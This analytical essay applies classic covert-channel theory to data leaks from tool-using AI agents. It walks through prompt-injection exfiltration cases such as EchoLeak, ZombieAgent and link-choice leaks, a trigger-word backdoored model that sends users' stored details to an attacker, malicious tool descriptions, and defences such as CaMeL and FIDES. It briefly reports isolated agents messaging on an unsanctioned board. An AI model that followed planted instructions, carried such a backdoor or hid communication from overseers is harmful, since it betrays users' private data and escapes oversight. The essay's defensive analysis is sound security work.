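The method starts from two lists. One contains the operations that programs can request. The other contains the attributes of shared resources, such as a file's lock or the amount of free disk space. Gligor describes the rest of the procedure:

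1. For each operation and each attribute, write R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.
2. Add indirect reads. If one operation reads attribute x, and another modifies x according to the value of attribute y, the first operation indirectly reads y. Repeat this until no new marks appear. The result is the transitive closure of the matrix.
3. Pick out every attribute that has both an R and an M, since one party may be able to signal to another through it.
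4. Dismiss the harmless cases. A case is harmless if the system already allows the two parties to communicate, if the receiver learns nothing useful, or if sender and receiver are the same program.
5. For each case that remains, look for a sequence of operations that would really carry a message.

The fifth step applies Kemmerer's minimum conditions, which include a way for sender and receiver to start the exchange and keep in step.

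Here is a matrix for the mailbox assistant. The first three operations belong to the assistant and the last three to the attacker. Brackets mark the indirect reads from step 2.

| Attribute | Search mail | Fetch page | Create ticket | Send mail | Read tracker | Read site log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in the mailbox | R | (R) | (R) | M | (R) | (R) |
| The agent's context | R, M | R, M | R, M | | (R) | (R) |
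| Tickets in the tracker | | | M | | R | |
| Lines in the site log | | M | | | | R |

The attacker reads the site log directly. The page fetcher adds lines to that log, and the model processes its whole context before choosing a page, so the lines depend on the context. Reading the log is therefore an indirect way of reading the context, and also the mailbox, because a mailbox search copies messages into the context. The same reasoning applies to the tracker.

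An analyst who applied step 4 literally to the assistant would dismiss both the tracker and the log, because the operator allows the assistant to communicate with outsiders, who are supposed to read the tickets. The step suits a mandatory policy that either permits or forbids all communication between two parties. For the assistant, the operator has to state the rule in terms of data, for example that nothing in the mailbox may reach outsiders. The attacker's two indirect reads in the first row violate that rule.

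Both are real channels. With the log, the assistant adds a line and the attacker sees it. The planted email starts the exchange, and the order of the lines keeps the assistant and the attacker synchronized.

### Flows that are not there

Flow analysis is more automatic and works on the text of a program or a formal specification. The statement `a := b` moves information from b to a. The statement `if v = k then w := b else w := c` also moves information from v to w, because anyone who sees w afterwards may learn something about v. A tool gives each variable a security level and tries to prove that information never flows to a variable at a lower level. An analyst has to check whether any flow the tool can't clear is a channel.

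Most of these flows are harmless. Gligor reports that analysts who used such a tool on SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, could not prove 68 formulas, but only 14 of the flows caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about 20 lines, and 116 were false.

One reason is that variables inside an operating system often have no fixed security level. In Gligor's example from Secure Xenix, the level of a message queue's variable depends on which program is using it. The system checks permissions before any program can change or view the variable, so no illegal flow happens. A tool that looks only at the form of the statements doesn't account for those checks.

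Other flows exist in the code, but no program can use them. UNIX uses the same internal function to read and write files. Some flows in that function occur only during writes, so a program can't exploit them by reading. The second and third steps of Kemmerer's method can produce similar false alarms, which is why the fifth step requires a working scenario.

Separating real channels from false ones takes skilled work. A method that also considers what the code means avoids many false flows, but applying it by hand to Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. Later, He and Gligor automated most of that work.

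Closing channels one by one is even harder with agents. An analyst can often show that a particular variable in an ordinary program doesn't depend on a secret, but a model's output may depend on anything in its context. The safe assumption is that the output depends on the whole context, so the mailbox matrix includes a flow from every message the assistant has read to every ticket it creates afterwards, although most tickets will reveal nothing private. Blocking every flow in the matrix would make the assistant useless.

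### Channels that the model leaves out

The opposite error, missing relevant operations, is more dangerous. Gligor compares two matrices for the same three variables in Secure Xenix, one from the reference manuals and the other from an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. More than half of the entries for the operations they did reveal lacked some marks.

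Formal specifications often omit the code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging. Developers regard that code as irrelevant to security, but its variables can still carry signals. Source code doesn't describe the hardware. A noninterference proof likewise covers only what the analyst included in the outsider's view.

The mailbox matrix has this fault too. It has no row for read markers or ticket locks, so it misses two of the seven channels that might be open to the attacker. Someone who knew that the mail system sends receipts could add a row, but the method doesn't supply that knowledge. An operator who connects an agent to another company's tool may have only the tool's description to work from, which is no better than a manual.

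*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* says it is "generally infeasible" to identify all the covert channels in a multilevel system (one that holds data at several levels of secrecy), and that even formal methods tend to miss timing channels.

### The argument in four premises

The case against closing channels one at a time has four premises:

1. Channels come from sharing.
2. Nobody can produce a rigorous list of the channels in a complex system, as Lampson suspected.
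3. A sender who loses one channel can move to another that is still open.
4. Removing a channel often removes or weakens a function that people want.

The first three imply that an operator who has closed every known channel still can't conclude that the data is safe. The fourth implies that the operator can't keep removing things until no channels remain. Closing channels one by one is likely to end with a channel still open or a system that no longer does its job.

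*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* supports the first premise by comparing separate and shared computers. If an organisation gives each level of secrecy its own computer and connects none of them, there are no covert channels, because nothing a program does on one machine affects another. If the levels share one processor and the system allocates time on demand, a less secret program can detect when the more secret ones are busy. The mailbox assistant likewise shares its tracker and one site's log with the attacker.

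The third premise is especially plausible for agents. To change channels, an attacker who relied on a Trojan horse had to write a new program and get it installed, while the mailbox attacker only has to send a different email.

The fourth premise usually holds, but it has exceptions. Suppose a secret program locks a less secret file while reading it so that nobody can change it halfway through. This creates the same channel as Lampson's file lock. The designer can remove the lock and have the program reread the file whenever it changes during a read. This closes the channel, and the program usually still gets a consistent copy. But if the file is long and changes often, the program may never finish reading it.

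### The payroll database

Moskowitz and Kang show how a mere acknowledgement can leak. Their example is a payroll program with three parts. An employee record and a record of hours worked are unclassified, while the pay record is secret. Each week the program does the following:

1. The employee record asks the pay record to calculate the week's pay.
2. The pay record reads the hours worked.
3. The pay record reports that it has finished.
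4. The employee record tells the hours record to reset the week's hours to zero.

The order matters because a reset before step 2 would erase hours not yet paid for. But the report in step 3 goes from a secret part of the system to an unclassified one. A malicious pay record could delay the report by different amounts, and unclassified programs could read data from the delays. The message is always the same, so inspecting its content would not reveal the leak.

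Other researchers had proposed a design without this channel. A filter between the levels answers the employee record immediately, whether or not the pay record has done anything, and blocks every later reply. The hours record keeps old versions of its data, so the pay record can still read the right figure after the reset. The hours record must not keep track of who has read it or when, since that would also leak information.

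Moskowitz and Kang point out that this design can lose data. If the request gets lost, the employee record receives no notice and resets the hours anyway. Because storage is limited, the system must also delete old versions at some point, and without confirmation that the pay record has read them, it may delete one that is still needed. An employee might therefore go unpaid without anyone on the unclassified side noticing.

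Agents face the same choice whenever they confirm that they have done something. Suppose the mailbox assistant sent outsiders a confirmation after dealing with their requests. The timing of each confirmation could depend on the user's private mail, but without confirmations, people wouldn't know whether to ask again.

Moskowitz and Kang hypothesize that designers can never remove every covert channel from many "practical" high-assurance systems, though one payroll program doesn't prove it. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* disputes the general claim. It argues that designers should give each processor a single level of secrecy and share only devices that can be built without covert channels, such as disk drives. But it accepts that a practical system apparently can't send data reliably from a lower level to a higher one without a covert channel, which is the difficulty in the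 payroll example. The paper recommends aiming for a design with no covert channels from the start, and calls the usual practice of removing some kinds of channel and tolerating the rest a mistake.

### EchoLeak and Microsoft's repairs

Makers of agent products have been fixing one kind of leak since 2023. When a chat assistant's reply contains an image, the user's browser requests it from whatever address the reply gives. If an injected instruction gets the model to put private data in that address, the site's owner can read the data in a log. Security researcher Johann Rehberger writes in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red, that he reported this flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat. In May 2023 Microsoft applied a browser rule that generally stopped images from loading.

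A related flaw later appeared in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the security firm Aim found the flaw in January 2025, named it EchoLeak, and published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. The attack began with an email and required no action from the user. According to Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the firm disclosed several versions of the attack to Microsoft.

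Copilot already had defences against such an attack. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how one email got past several of them in turn, including a classifier that looked for injected instructions and a filter that removed links. The programmer Simon Willison called the attack an extended variant of ones he had already seen in a dozen products.

A year later the security firm Varonis described another leak from Copilot, SearchLeak, which combined three weaknesses. First, a link could carry instructions to Copilot's search function once the victim clicked it. Second, the browser requested an image before Microsoft's filter had cleaned the reply. Third, the browser restricted which sites could supply images, but the allowed sites included Bing's image search, which would itself fetch an address that the attacker chose. According to The Next Web, the link led to a genuine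 Microsoft site, so tools that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to flag it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

This history supports the second premise better than the third. SearchLeak used a known kind of channel, image requests, through a path that Microsoft's restrictions didn't cover. A list of allowed sites depends on assumptions about what those sites can do, and this one didn't account for what Bing could do on a visitor's behalf. Anthropic found the same problem with its own API when files leaked from Claude Cowork. Security researchers found the flaws in both Copilot cases, so those cases show what an attacker could have done, not how often anyone did it.

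### ZombieAgent and OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT test the third premise more directly, because they changed which web addresses the model could request. Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023, and that December OpenAI added its first check on addresses. He later found ways past the check and discovered that the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

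*ZombieAgent*, a report by Zvika Babo of the security firm Radware, describes an attack that got around one of OpenAI's fixes. Earlier attacks had given ChatGPT a link and told it to add private data to the end. OpenAI therefore stopped ChatGPT from changing links, so that it could open only those it had received in full. Babo's attack supplied a set of complete links in an email, and ChatGPT sent the data by choosing which of them to open. The rule didn't block this because ChatGPT hadn't built or altered any links.

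The attack thus chose among fixed addresses instead of building new ones. Radware reported it to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced the attack on 8 January. Radware sells protection for AI agents and so has an interest in alarming results, but the company that handles OpenAI's vulnerability reports reproduced the attack.

Rehberger says he publicly described a version of this route in 2023, about two years before OpenAI's rule left it open.

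Radware found a similar gap in another of OpenAI's restrictions. ChatGPT can store notes about a user in its memory, and it can read the user's email through connectors, which are links to outside services. OpenAI had tried to stop ChatGPT from using both in a single chat, presumably because a malicious email could otherwise plant a permanent instruction in memory. The restriction stopped ChatGPT from using memory after connectors, but not connectors after memory. A malicious file could still plant an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker in later chats.

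In January 2026 OpenAI published a stricter rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. Under this rule, an agent may automatically open only addresses that a separate web crawler has already found. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has seen is unlikely to contain a user's private data. For any other address, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI doesn't say whether this rule was the December fix.

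| OpenAI's repair | What it stopped | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Check on addresses, from December 2023 | Some requests to an attacker's site | Requests that passed the check, or came from apps without it |
| No changes to addresses | Adding private data to a link | The choice among addresses the attacker supplied |
| Only addresses the crawler has found, described in January 2026 | Opening unknown addresses automatically | The choice among pages the crawler has found |

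Rehberger notes that OpenAI acknowledges the last leak. Anyone with a fairly large website probably already has enough indexed pages to exploit it. With 36 indexed pages, each request carries at most 5.2 bits, so leaking a 128-bit key takes 25 requests.

He suggests that OpenAI could also stop an agent from opening the same address twice in one session. The effect would depend on how many pages the attacker has. With 36 pages, leaking the key would take 30 requests if they arrived in order. If the order were lost, the attacker would learn only which pages the agent had opened, which is at most 36 bits. The mailbox attacker's site has 1,000 pages, so 13 requests would still be enough with the order, and 19 without it.

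OpenAI could close the channel by requiring the user's approval before the agent opens anything, but the agent would then be much less useful. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not relying on a short list of trusted sites. It argues that strict lists cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. Restricting the agent can therefore weaken the protection as well.

### Objections

A computer has a finite number of parts, so a team that keeps working can eventually reach the last channel in a small, stable system. The proof about storage channels in seL4 is an example. This is harder for Copilot and ChatGPT because they are large and change constantly, and each new tool adds attributes to the matrix.

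The objection is stronger if the operator lists what outsiders can observe instead of everything the agent can do. The mailbox attacker can see the tracker, one log, and perhaps receipts and locked tickets, which is a short enough list to check. Better repairs also cover whole classes of channel. OpenAI's crawler rule applies to every address, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a ban on changing addresses blocks only one way of using them. But under the crawler rule, the agent's choice of page can still leak information. Researchers have therefore also tried tracking private data inside the agent, so that software can refuse a page request if private data influenced it.

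Another objection is that each repair makes the attacker's work harder. Rehberger says that the problem isn't solved but that attacks have become more complex, and he calls OpenAI's new rule a significant improvement. The repairs do make it harder to steal large amounts of data. Before them, a single request could carry a whole paragraph. An attacker who has to use one request per character needs about 20,000 requests for a ten-page document, which an operator could hardly overlook. But the key still takes only 25 requests, and the medical test result takes one. The extra work also falls mainly on the first attacker, because others can copy a published method.

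Narrow channels still matter even though attackers prefer the widest one available, because attackers can turn to them once the wider ones are closed. Operators should still close the widest channels first. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* rejects a related assumption, that a channel too hard for developers to remove must also be too hard for attackers to use. It accepts that some installations can tolerate a channel if writing a Trojan horse to exploit it would cost more than the data is worth. That reasoning is weaker for LLM agents when an attacker can exploit the channel by emailing instructions to the agent instead of writing a Trojan horse.

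## What changes when an agent holds many tools

The leaks from Copilot and ChatGPT each depended on several features working together, and every tool that an operator adds gives an attacker more features to combine. A leak needs a route from a tool that reads something private to a tool whose effects an outsider can see. An agent with n tools has

n(n − 1)

ordered pairs of different tools, because any tool can supply the data and any of the others can send it out. The mailbox assistant's three tools make 6 pairs. Ten tools make 90, and 50 make 2,450.

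Most pairs of tools are harmless. In the mailbox example, only two of the six can leak mail, the ones that combine the mailbox with the tracker or the page fetcher. If r tools read private data and w tools have effects that outsiders can see, at most r × w pairs are dangerous, counting a tool that does both as a pair with itself. An agent with 5 tools of each kind has up to 25 dangerous pairs, and one with 20 of each has up to 400.

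Many pairs of programs on an ordinary computer share nothing that could carry a signal. An agent's tools all share its context, so an operator can't rule out a leak between two tools just because their purposes are unrelated. But the shared context also lets the operator check each tool separately, asking whether it returns private data and whether outsiders can see its effects. For 50 tools, that takes 100 answers, compared with 2,450 for checking every ordered pair.

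### Adding up the capacities

An agent can also use several channels at once. Suppose that in each round the mailbox assistant picks one of 1,000 pages, waits one of four lengths of time before fetching it, creates a ticket with one of 16 natural titles, and either locks the ticket or doesn't. The attacker can tell apart

1,000 × 4 × 16 × 2 = 128,000

combinations, which is 17.0 bits. That is the sum of the four channels' separate capacities: 9.97, 2, 4 and 1. Eight rounds are enough for the 128-bit key, compared with 13 fetches if the assistant uses only the choice of page.

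Gligor's rule for operating systems is also to add the capacities of channels that run in parallel. The sender and receiver also need to synchronize only once for the whole group, so each channel has less overhead than it would alone. The US criteria did not require or recommend that evaluators count this effect, but Gligor advised evaluators to consider it.

The omission matters for the Orange Book's thresholds. A system could have 50 channels that each carry 0.09 bits per second, just below the rate at which the guideline asks for auditing. One channel would take 24 minutes to leak the key, but all 50 together would take 28 seconds. An operator's per-tool limits have the same weakness. If each tool may leak at most 20 bits, no single tool can leak the key, but seven tools together can.

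The capacities add exactly only if the noise on each channel is independent of the noise on the others. If the same noise affects two channels, their combined capacity can be much larger than the sum. For example, the earlier agent's ticket records whether a hidden coin flip matched the first bit of the key. If the agent also fetches one of two pages depending on how the coin landed, the ticket and the page together reveal the bit, though neither does alone.

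### Secure parts that leak when joined

Similar problems arise from connecting components that have each passed a security proof. Generalized noninterference extends noninterference to systems whose behaviour is partly unpredictable. It requires, roughly, that anything outsiders see with one set of secret inputs they could also have seen with any other. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) showed that a system built from two components with this property can lack it.

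Here is a small example with two tools. One of them posts a public bit in two steps:

1. The tool draws a random bit r and returns it privately to the agent.
2. The agent gives the tool two private bits, x and y. The tool posts a 1 if x + y + r is odd and a 0 if it is even.

For any fixed x and y, the public bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so outsiders learn nothing. Outsiders can't see any effects of the other tool, which stores private notes and returns them on request, so each tool is secure on its own.

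Suppose the agent saves r in its notes and passes it to the posting tool as y. The sum becomes x + 2r, which is odd exactly when x is 1. The public bit is then x, which could be a bit of the key.

The leak depends on feedback, because the posting tool's output comes back to it as an input. McCullough conjectured that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved this, and also showed how to connect components so that noninterference survives when there is feedback. An agent's loop creates feedback, since the harness adds each tool's result to the context that determines the next call. A marketplace that reviews tools one at a time therefore can't show that an agent using several of them is secure, even if every review is correct.

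Military computing had a simpler version of the problem. The rules generally allowed a highly rated computer to hold data from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret, but not from Unclassified to Top Secret. Connecting one computer of each permitted kind at the Secret level created the forbidden range. An agent has a similar problem if one tool may copy mail into a private wiki and another may publish pages from that wiki, because together they can make the mail public.

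### Dangerous combinations in real products

If this theory is right, serious leaks should come from features that seem acceptable separately. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison described such a flaw in May 2026 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, which looks safe because only the user reads it. But the messages could contain images from outside addresses, so opening a message could leak data through the same kind of image request as in Bing Chat.

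The data could include download links from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, that work without a login. Such a link is short but gives the attacker a file of any size, so an upper bound on the bits that leave the agent would greatly understate the damage.

Sometimes one product contains the whole combination. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets users mix tools from different makers. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes a flaw in GitHub's MCP tool. The tool could read public issues that an attacker might have written, read private code, and publish proposed changes containing that code. An operator who counts pairs of products would miss this, so operators have to count functions instead.

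Willison notes that companies promptly fixed almost all the leaks he had collected from their own products, usually by blocking the route by which data got out. Nobody can do that when a user combines tools from several companies.

Shared tools can also connect agents that an operator meant to keep apart. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board.

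### A fetch that only reads

A tool that only reads web pages should be able to leak anything in an agent's context, because each request adds a line to the log of whoever runs the site. Ayush Paul showed this with Anthropic's Claude chat assistant, in an attack that Willison described in July 2026. Operators may miss this risk and regard such a tool as safe to add to any agent.

Claude could open only addresses the user had typed, its search tool had returned, or a page it had already fetched had linked to. This stopped an injected instruction from making Claude add private data to an address. Paul built a site whose pages offered many links and told Claude it had to follow them to identify its user. The sequence of links Claude chose gave Paul the user's name, home city and employer.

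If a page has 26 links, each choice of which one to follow can carry up to 4.7 bits, so ten choices can carry up to 47 bits. As with ChatGPT, the rule let the agent choose among permitted addresses. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

### Memory and leaks that add up

Claude knew those facts from its memories of earlier conversations, so the user did not have to mention them in the conversation that leaked them. Memory also weakens limits that apply to a single session (one run of the agent, starting with an empty context). If an operator allows 20 bits per session, seven sessions are enough to leak the key. Saved notes can record how much the agent has already sent. Even without notes, the attacker can send another email asking for the next part, because the key stays in the mailbox.

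Zhang and Pei (2026) studied how leaks accumulate within one conversation in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. In their attack, Back-Reveal, the attacker trains an open model to behave normally unless a request contains certain ordinary words from a chosen field, such as dementia care, then offers it for download. When those words appear, the model reads what the agent has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in what looks like a search request. The attack does not rely on prompt injection.

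This is close to Lampson's original case, in which the owner wrote the service. It also needs both tools, because the agent has to read the data from memory and then send it out through the search tool.

Zhang and Pei tested models of 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters in three fields, using invented user data. The hidden behaviour started in 94% to 99% of requests that contained the trigger words. With triggers of two or more words, it started in at most 0.3% of 5,000 general requests. The models' scores on a standard conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%, so a user who tried one would probably notice nothing.

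The attacker's server can also answer the search with text that steers the conversation towards details the attacker still lacks. Only 27% to 40% of this text got past the ranking software and a filter for injected instructions when it contained open instructions, compared with 81% to 87% after a model had rewritten it as ordinary factual prose. Both defenses check what comes into the agent, but neither inspects the outgoing request that carries the private data.

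The evidence on accumulation is weaker because Zhang and Pei estimated it from the rates above instead of measuring it over whole conversations. They assumed that a user had ten personal details and that each successful turn leaked up to two new ones. They estimated that about 7.8 details would leak in five turns if the user always continued the conversation, and 5.2, 2.6 or 0.8 if the chance of continuing at each turn was 75%, 50% or 25%.

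The paper's formula gives only about 5.2 to 6.5 details for the fully cooperative user, depending on the filters, so these totals are rough. The calculation still supports the general point that several turns leak more than a single turn does. It does not cover leaks across separate sessions, where memory should matter most.

Among other defences, Zhang and Pei suggest separating tools that read memory from tools that send requests, and limiting how much each tool can send. The separation directly addresses the danger of combining the two. The limits would have to cover all the tools together, since their capacities add up.

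### What an untrusted tool learns

By Lampson's transitivity rule, the operator has to trust or confine every tool that the agent calls. Each added tool makes this harder. If every tool had an independent 1% chance of being malicious, an agent with 10 tools would have about a 10% chance of holding at least one malicious tool, and an agent with 50 would have about a 39% chance.

A tool normally can't access the agent's context. It receives only its arguments, the values the agent passes when calling it. The agent is now Lampson's customer, and the tool is the service. If someone else runs the tool on their own server, they learn everything in the arguments as soon as the call arrives.

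*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of its context an agent will put in a tool's arguments. The attacker publishes a tool and controls its name and description, which the agent reads when deciding what to call. The attack succeeds if the agent chooses the tool and copies its context into the arguments.

The researchers trained a small language model by trial and error to write tool descriptions that lead an agent to choose the tool and pass it the user's context. They built 800 simulated users, each with a request, a conversation history and three to five harmless tools. A description scored zero if the agent ignored the tool. Otherwise, the score rose with the similarity between the arguments the agent passed and the user's real context.

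They then tested the results on 200 new simulated users. The agent used an open model with 8 billion parameters. It chose the malicious tool for 92% of users when the target was the user's request, 89% when it was the conversation history and 86% when it was the list of installed tools. When the agent chose the tool, it copied the request into the arguments almost word for word. The copied history was 85% similar to the original, and the arguments named 65% of the installed tools on average. Three OpenAI models not used in the training chose the tool 56% to 85% of the time.

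The attack was weaker against a commercial agent. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools, picked the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases. The number of tools may explain some of this difference. In the simulations, the agent chose the malicious tool less often as the researchers added harmless ones, presumably because it had more alternatives for each call. A larger set of tools is more likely to include a malicious one, but the agent may call it less often.

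Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 malicious tool descriptions and 200 harmless ones, and the detectors missed 97% to 100% of the malicious ones. The malicious descriptions present the full context as something the tool needs to work properly, as those of many legitimate tools do, and contain no open command to steal data.

Two models with extra training against prompt injection chose the malicious tool much less often than their base model. But the base model picked the right tool for only 18% of ordinary requests, so the result is weak evidence about capable agents.

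The attack requires the user to install the malicious tool, and the experiments did not test how often people would. Jia and colleagues also did not test the code that would forward the data to an attacker, which earlier work had covered. In most cases the malicious tool was the agent's first and only call, so the experiments show leaks of the initial context, not of what other tools returned. The mailbox assistant, for example, would leak the user's request but not the key. An attack that waited until the agent had searched the mailbox could be worse, but Jia and colleagues leave this to future work.

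They also discuss checking the arguments before each call. This is difficult because legitimate tools need some of the context too. A translation tool, for example, has to receive the text it translates.

### Two rules of thumb

An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from such an agent, so users should avoid the combination entirely. The rule applies to the agent's whole set of tools, as the theory requires, and users need to answer only three questions about each tool.

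The three capabilities are not equally good ones to remove, however:

| Capability removed | What this stops | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Every leak of that data | Private facts that come back through memory |
| Untrusted content | Instructions planted in mail or web pages | Accidental leaks, and leaks by a model or tool that is itself malicious |
| External communication | Leaks through the outputs the operator has counted | Data in effects the operator has overlooked, such as image requests or delays |

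Removing untrusted content is the weakest choice, because the assistant that fetches a page about treatment after reading a positive test result can reveal the result without any text from an attacker. Back-Reveal doesn't need such text either, since the malicious behaviour is in the model. Willison usually recommends cutting off communication. He praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting introduced in June 2026, because it limits outgoing requests with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

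The best evidence that an agent can safely have all three comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%, but they came from only 72 scenarios, so the evidence is weaker than 720 independent attempts would provide. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as a normal step.

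Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or some other reliable check.

This rule is broader than Willison's because it includes changes of state. It covers harm such as deleting files, and also storage channels such as a locked ticket, which an operator might not think of as communication.

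Checking each session separately can miss data carried from one session to the next. Suppose the mailbox assistant reads mail in the morning with its ticket and page tools switched off, and the harness automatically saves a summary. In the afternoon, the assistant creates tickets and reads no mail, but the summary is in its context. Neither session seems to break the rule, yet the summary may contain both the key and the attacker's instruction. The operator has to treat saved notes as both private data and untrusted input, or delete them between sessions.

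Human supervision is also a weak fallback. In a study that Anthropic cites in support of auto mode, 1,053 paid developers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal permission request, and only 13.6% refused it. According to Anthropic, auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. A person approving 13 ordinary page requests would be even less likely to notice that together they spell out a key.

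Both rules count the mailbox assistant as unsafe. Without the page fetcher it could still leak through tickets, and without the tracker as well it could do little more than summarise mail. Yet most of its tickets may be unrelated to anything private. Neither rule distinguishes those tickets from the ones the key has influenced, because both depend on what the agent can do and not on where each piece of data came from.

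## Tracking and blocking information flow inside the agent

To tell a harmless ticket from one that the key has influenced, a system has to know where its data came from. Information-flow control labels every piece of data and checks the labels before anything leaves. It forbids a flow, such as the one from the mailbox to the tracker, through any channel, so in principle nobody has to list the channels. But the software that checks the labels can detect only some kinds of flow.

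### Labels and lattices

A label is a tag that travels with data and records how secret or trustworthy the data is. Dorothy Denning's lattice model, from the 1970s, defines how labels combine. The labels are ordered, and data may move up the order but not down. Any two labels have a join, the lowest label at or above both. Whatever a program computes from two inputs gets the join of their labels, so a mixture of secret and public data counts as secret.

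The Bell–LaPadula model applies the same idea to military classification levels. It combines the *-property (often called "no write down") from Lipner's reply to Lampson with a rule that a program may read only data at or below its own level.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses more detailed labels for agents. One label is the set of people allowed to read the data, and the join of two such labels is their intersection. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A separate integrity label lists everyone who might have written the data. The join of two integrity labels is their union, because any writer of either document could have influenced the summary.

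In the mailbox example, the user and the colleague may read the message with the key, and the user and the attacker may read the attacker's email. Only the user may read anything computed from both. Since outsiders can read the tracker, the rule against writing down forbids a ticket based on those two messages, whatever the ticket contains.

### Explicit and implicit flows

An explicit flow copies data into an output:

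```
title = test_result
create_ticket(title)
```

In an implicit flow, the data decides what the program does:

```
if test_result == "positive":
    create_ticket("Book a follow-up")
```

The text of this ticket never changes, but whether the ticket appears reveals the test result. A negative result is harder to track. When the result is positive, software that follows values while a program runs can copy a label from `test_result` to `title`. When it is negative, the program skips the ticket, so there is no new value to label.

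One remedy is for everything inside the `if`, and every variable that either branch could change, to inherit the condition's label. The software then has to examine both branches, including the one the program did not take.

A language model makes tracking even harder. Its output may depend on its whole context, so the safe rule is to label the output with the join of all the labels in that context. Under that rule, the mailbox assistant could no longer use the tracker or the page fetcher after reading messages from two different senders. Two recent designs avoid this by keeping sensitive or untrusted data away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

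### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, in 2025. It builds on a pattern that Willison had proposed two years earlier, with one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
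2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It keeps each result in a variable, with tags that record where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL's name for these tags is capabilities.
3. If a step involves understanding free text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in another tagged variable.
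4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

In one of their examples, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message. Text planted in the channel can't add a step, because the planner never reads it. It might still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The policy can block this by refusing to send a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

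Because the whole program exists before any tool runs, other software can check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues built a checker that searches every path through the program for one that breaks a rule, such as a path that sends a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it sends the planner a description of the path, and the planner tries again. The checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it rejects some safe programs.

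### The mailbox assistant under CaMeL

Suppose the user asks the assistant to open a ticket for every task that someone mentions in the project mail. The planner might write:

```
mails = search_mail("Project X")
tasks = ask_quarantined("List the tasks in these messages", mails)
for task in tasks:
    create_ticket(task)
```

The search returns the colleague's message with the key and the attacker's email. The quarantined model reads both, and the attacker's text may cause it to list the key as a task. The model can't create a ticket itself, so the key ends up in the variable `tasks`. Tags on that variable mark the value as coming partly from the attacker and readable only by the user. When the program tries to create the ticket, a policy compares the permitted readers with the tracker's readers and blocks the call.

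The same policy blocks every genuine ticket, because their titles came from the same two messages. The operator could have the program use a fixed title, such as "New task in project mail", which carries no restriction. The tickets would then go through, but their number would still equal the number of tasks the quarantined model listed, so an attacker who controls that list could still use the ticket count as a channel.

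### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, call their system FIDES. Its planner works step by step like an ordinary agent, and the software around it keeps a running label for the planner's context:

1. Each tool result arrives with a label on every field, so the date of an email can count as trusted while its body does not.
2. If adding a field would raise the context's label, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
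3. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents.
4. The planner can also have an isolated model, which has no tools, answer a question about a variable. The answer goes into a new variable.
5. If the planner needs to see a value, it can open the variable, which raises the label of its context.
6. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy.

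One policy permits consequential actions, such as bank transfers, only if they depend solely on trusted data. Another permits the agent to send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The planner in FIDES can see trusted results and change its plan, while CaMeL's planner has to anticipate every case when it writes the program. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that checks the last three emails for a meeting request and adds any meeting to the calendar. The isolated model answers yes or no, and the planner reads the answer. If the answer is yes, the isolated model puts the meeting details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without seeing the details.

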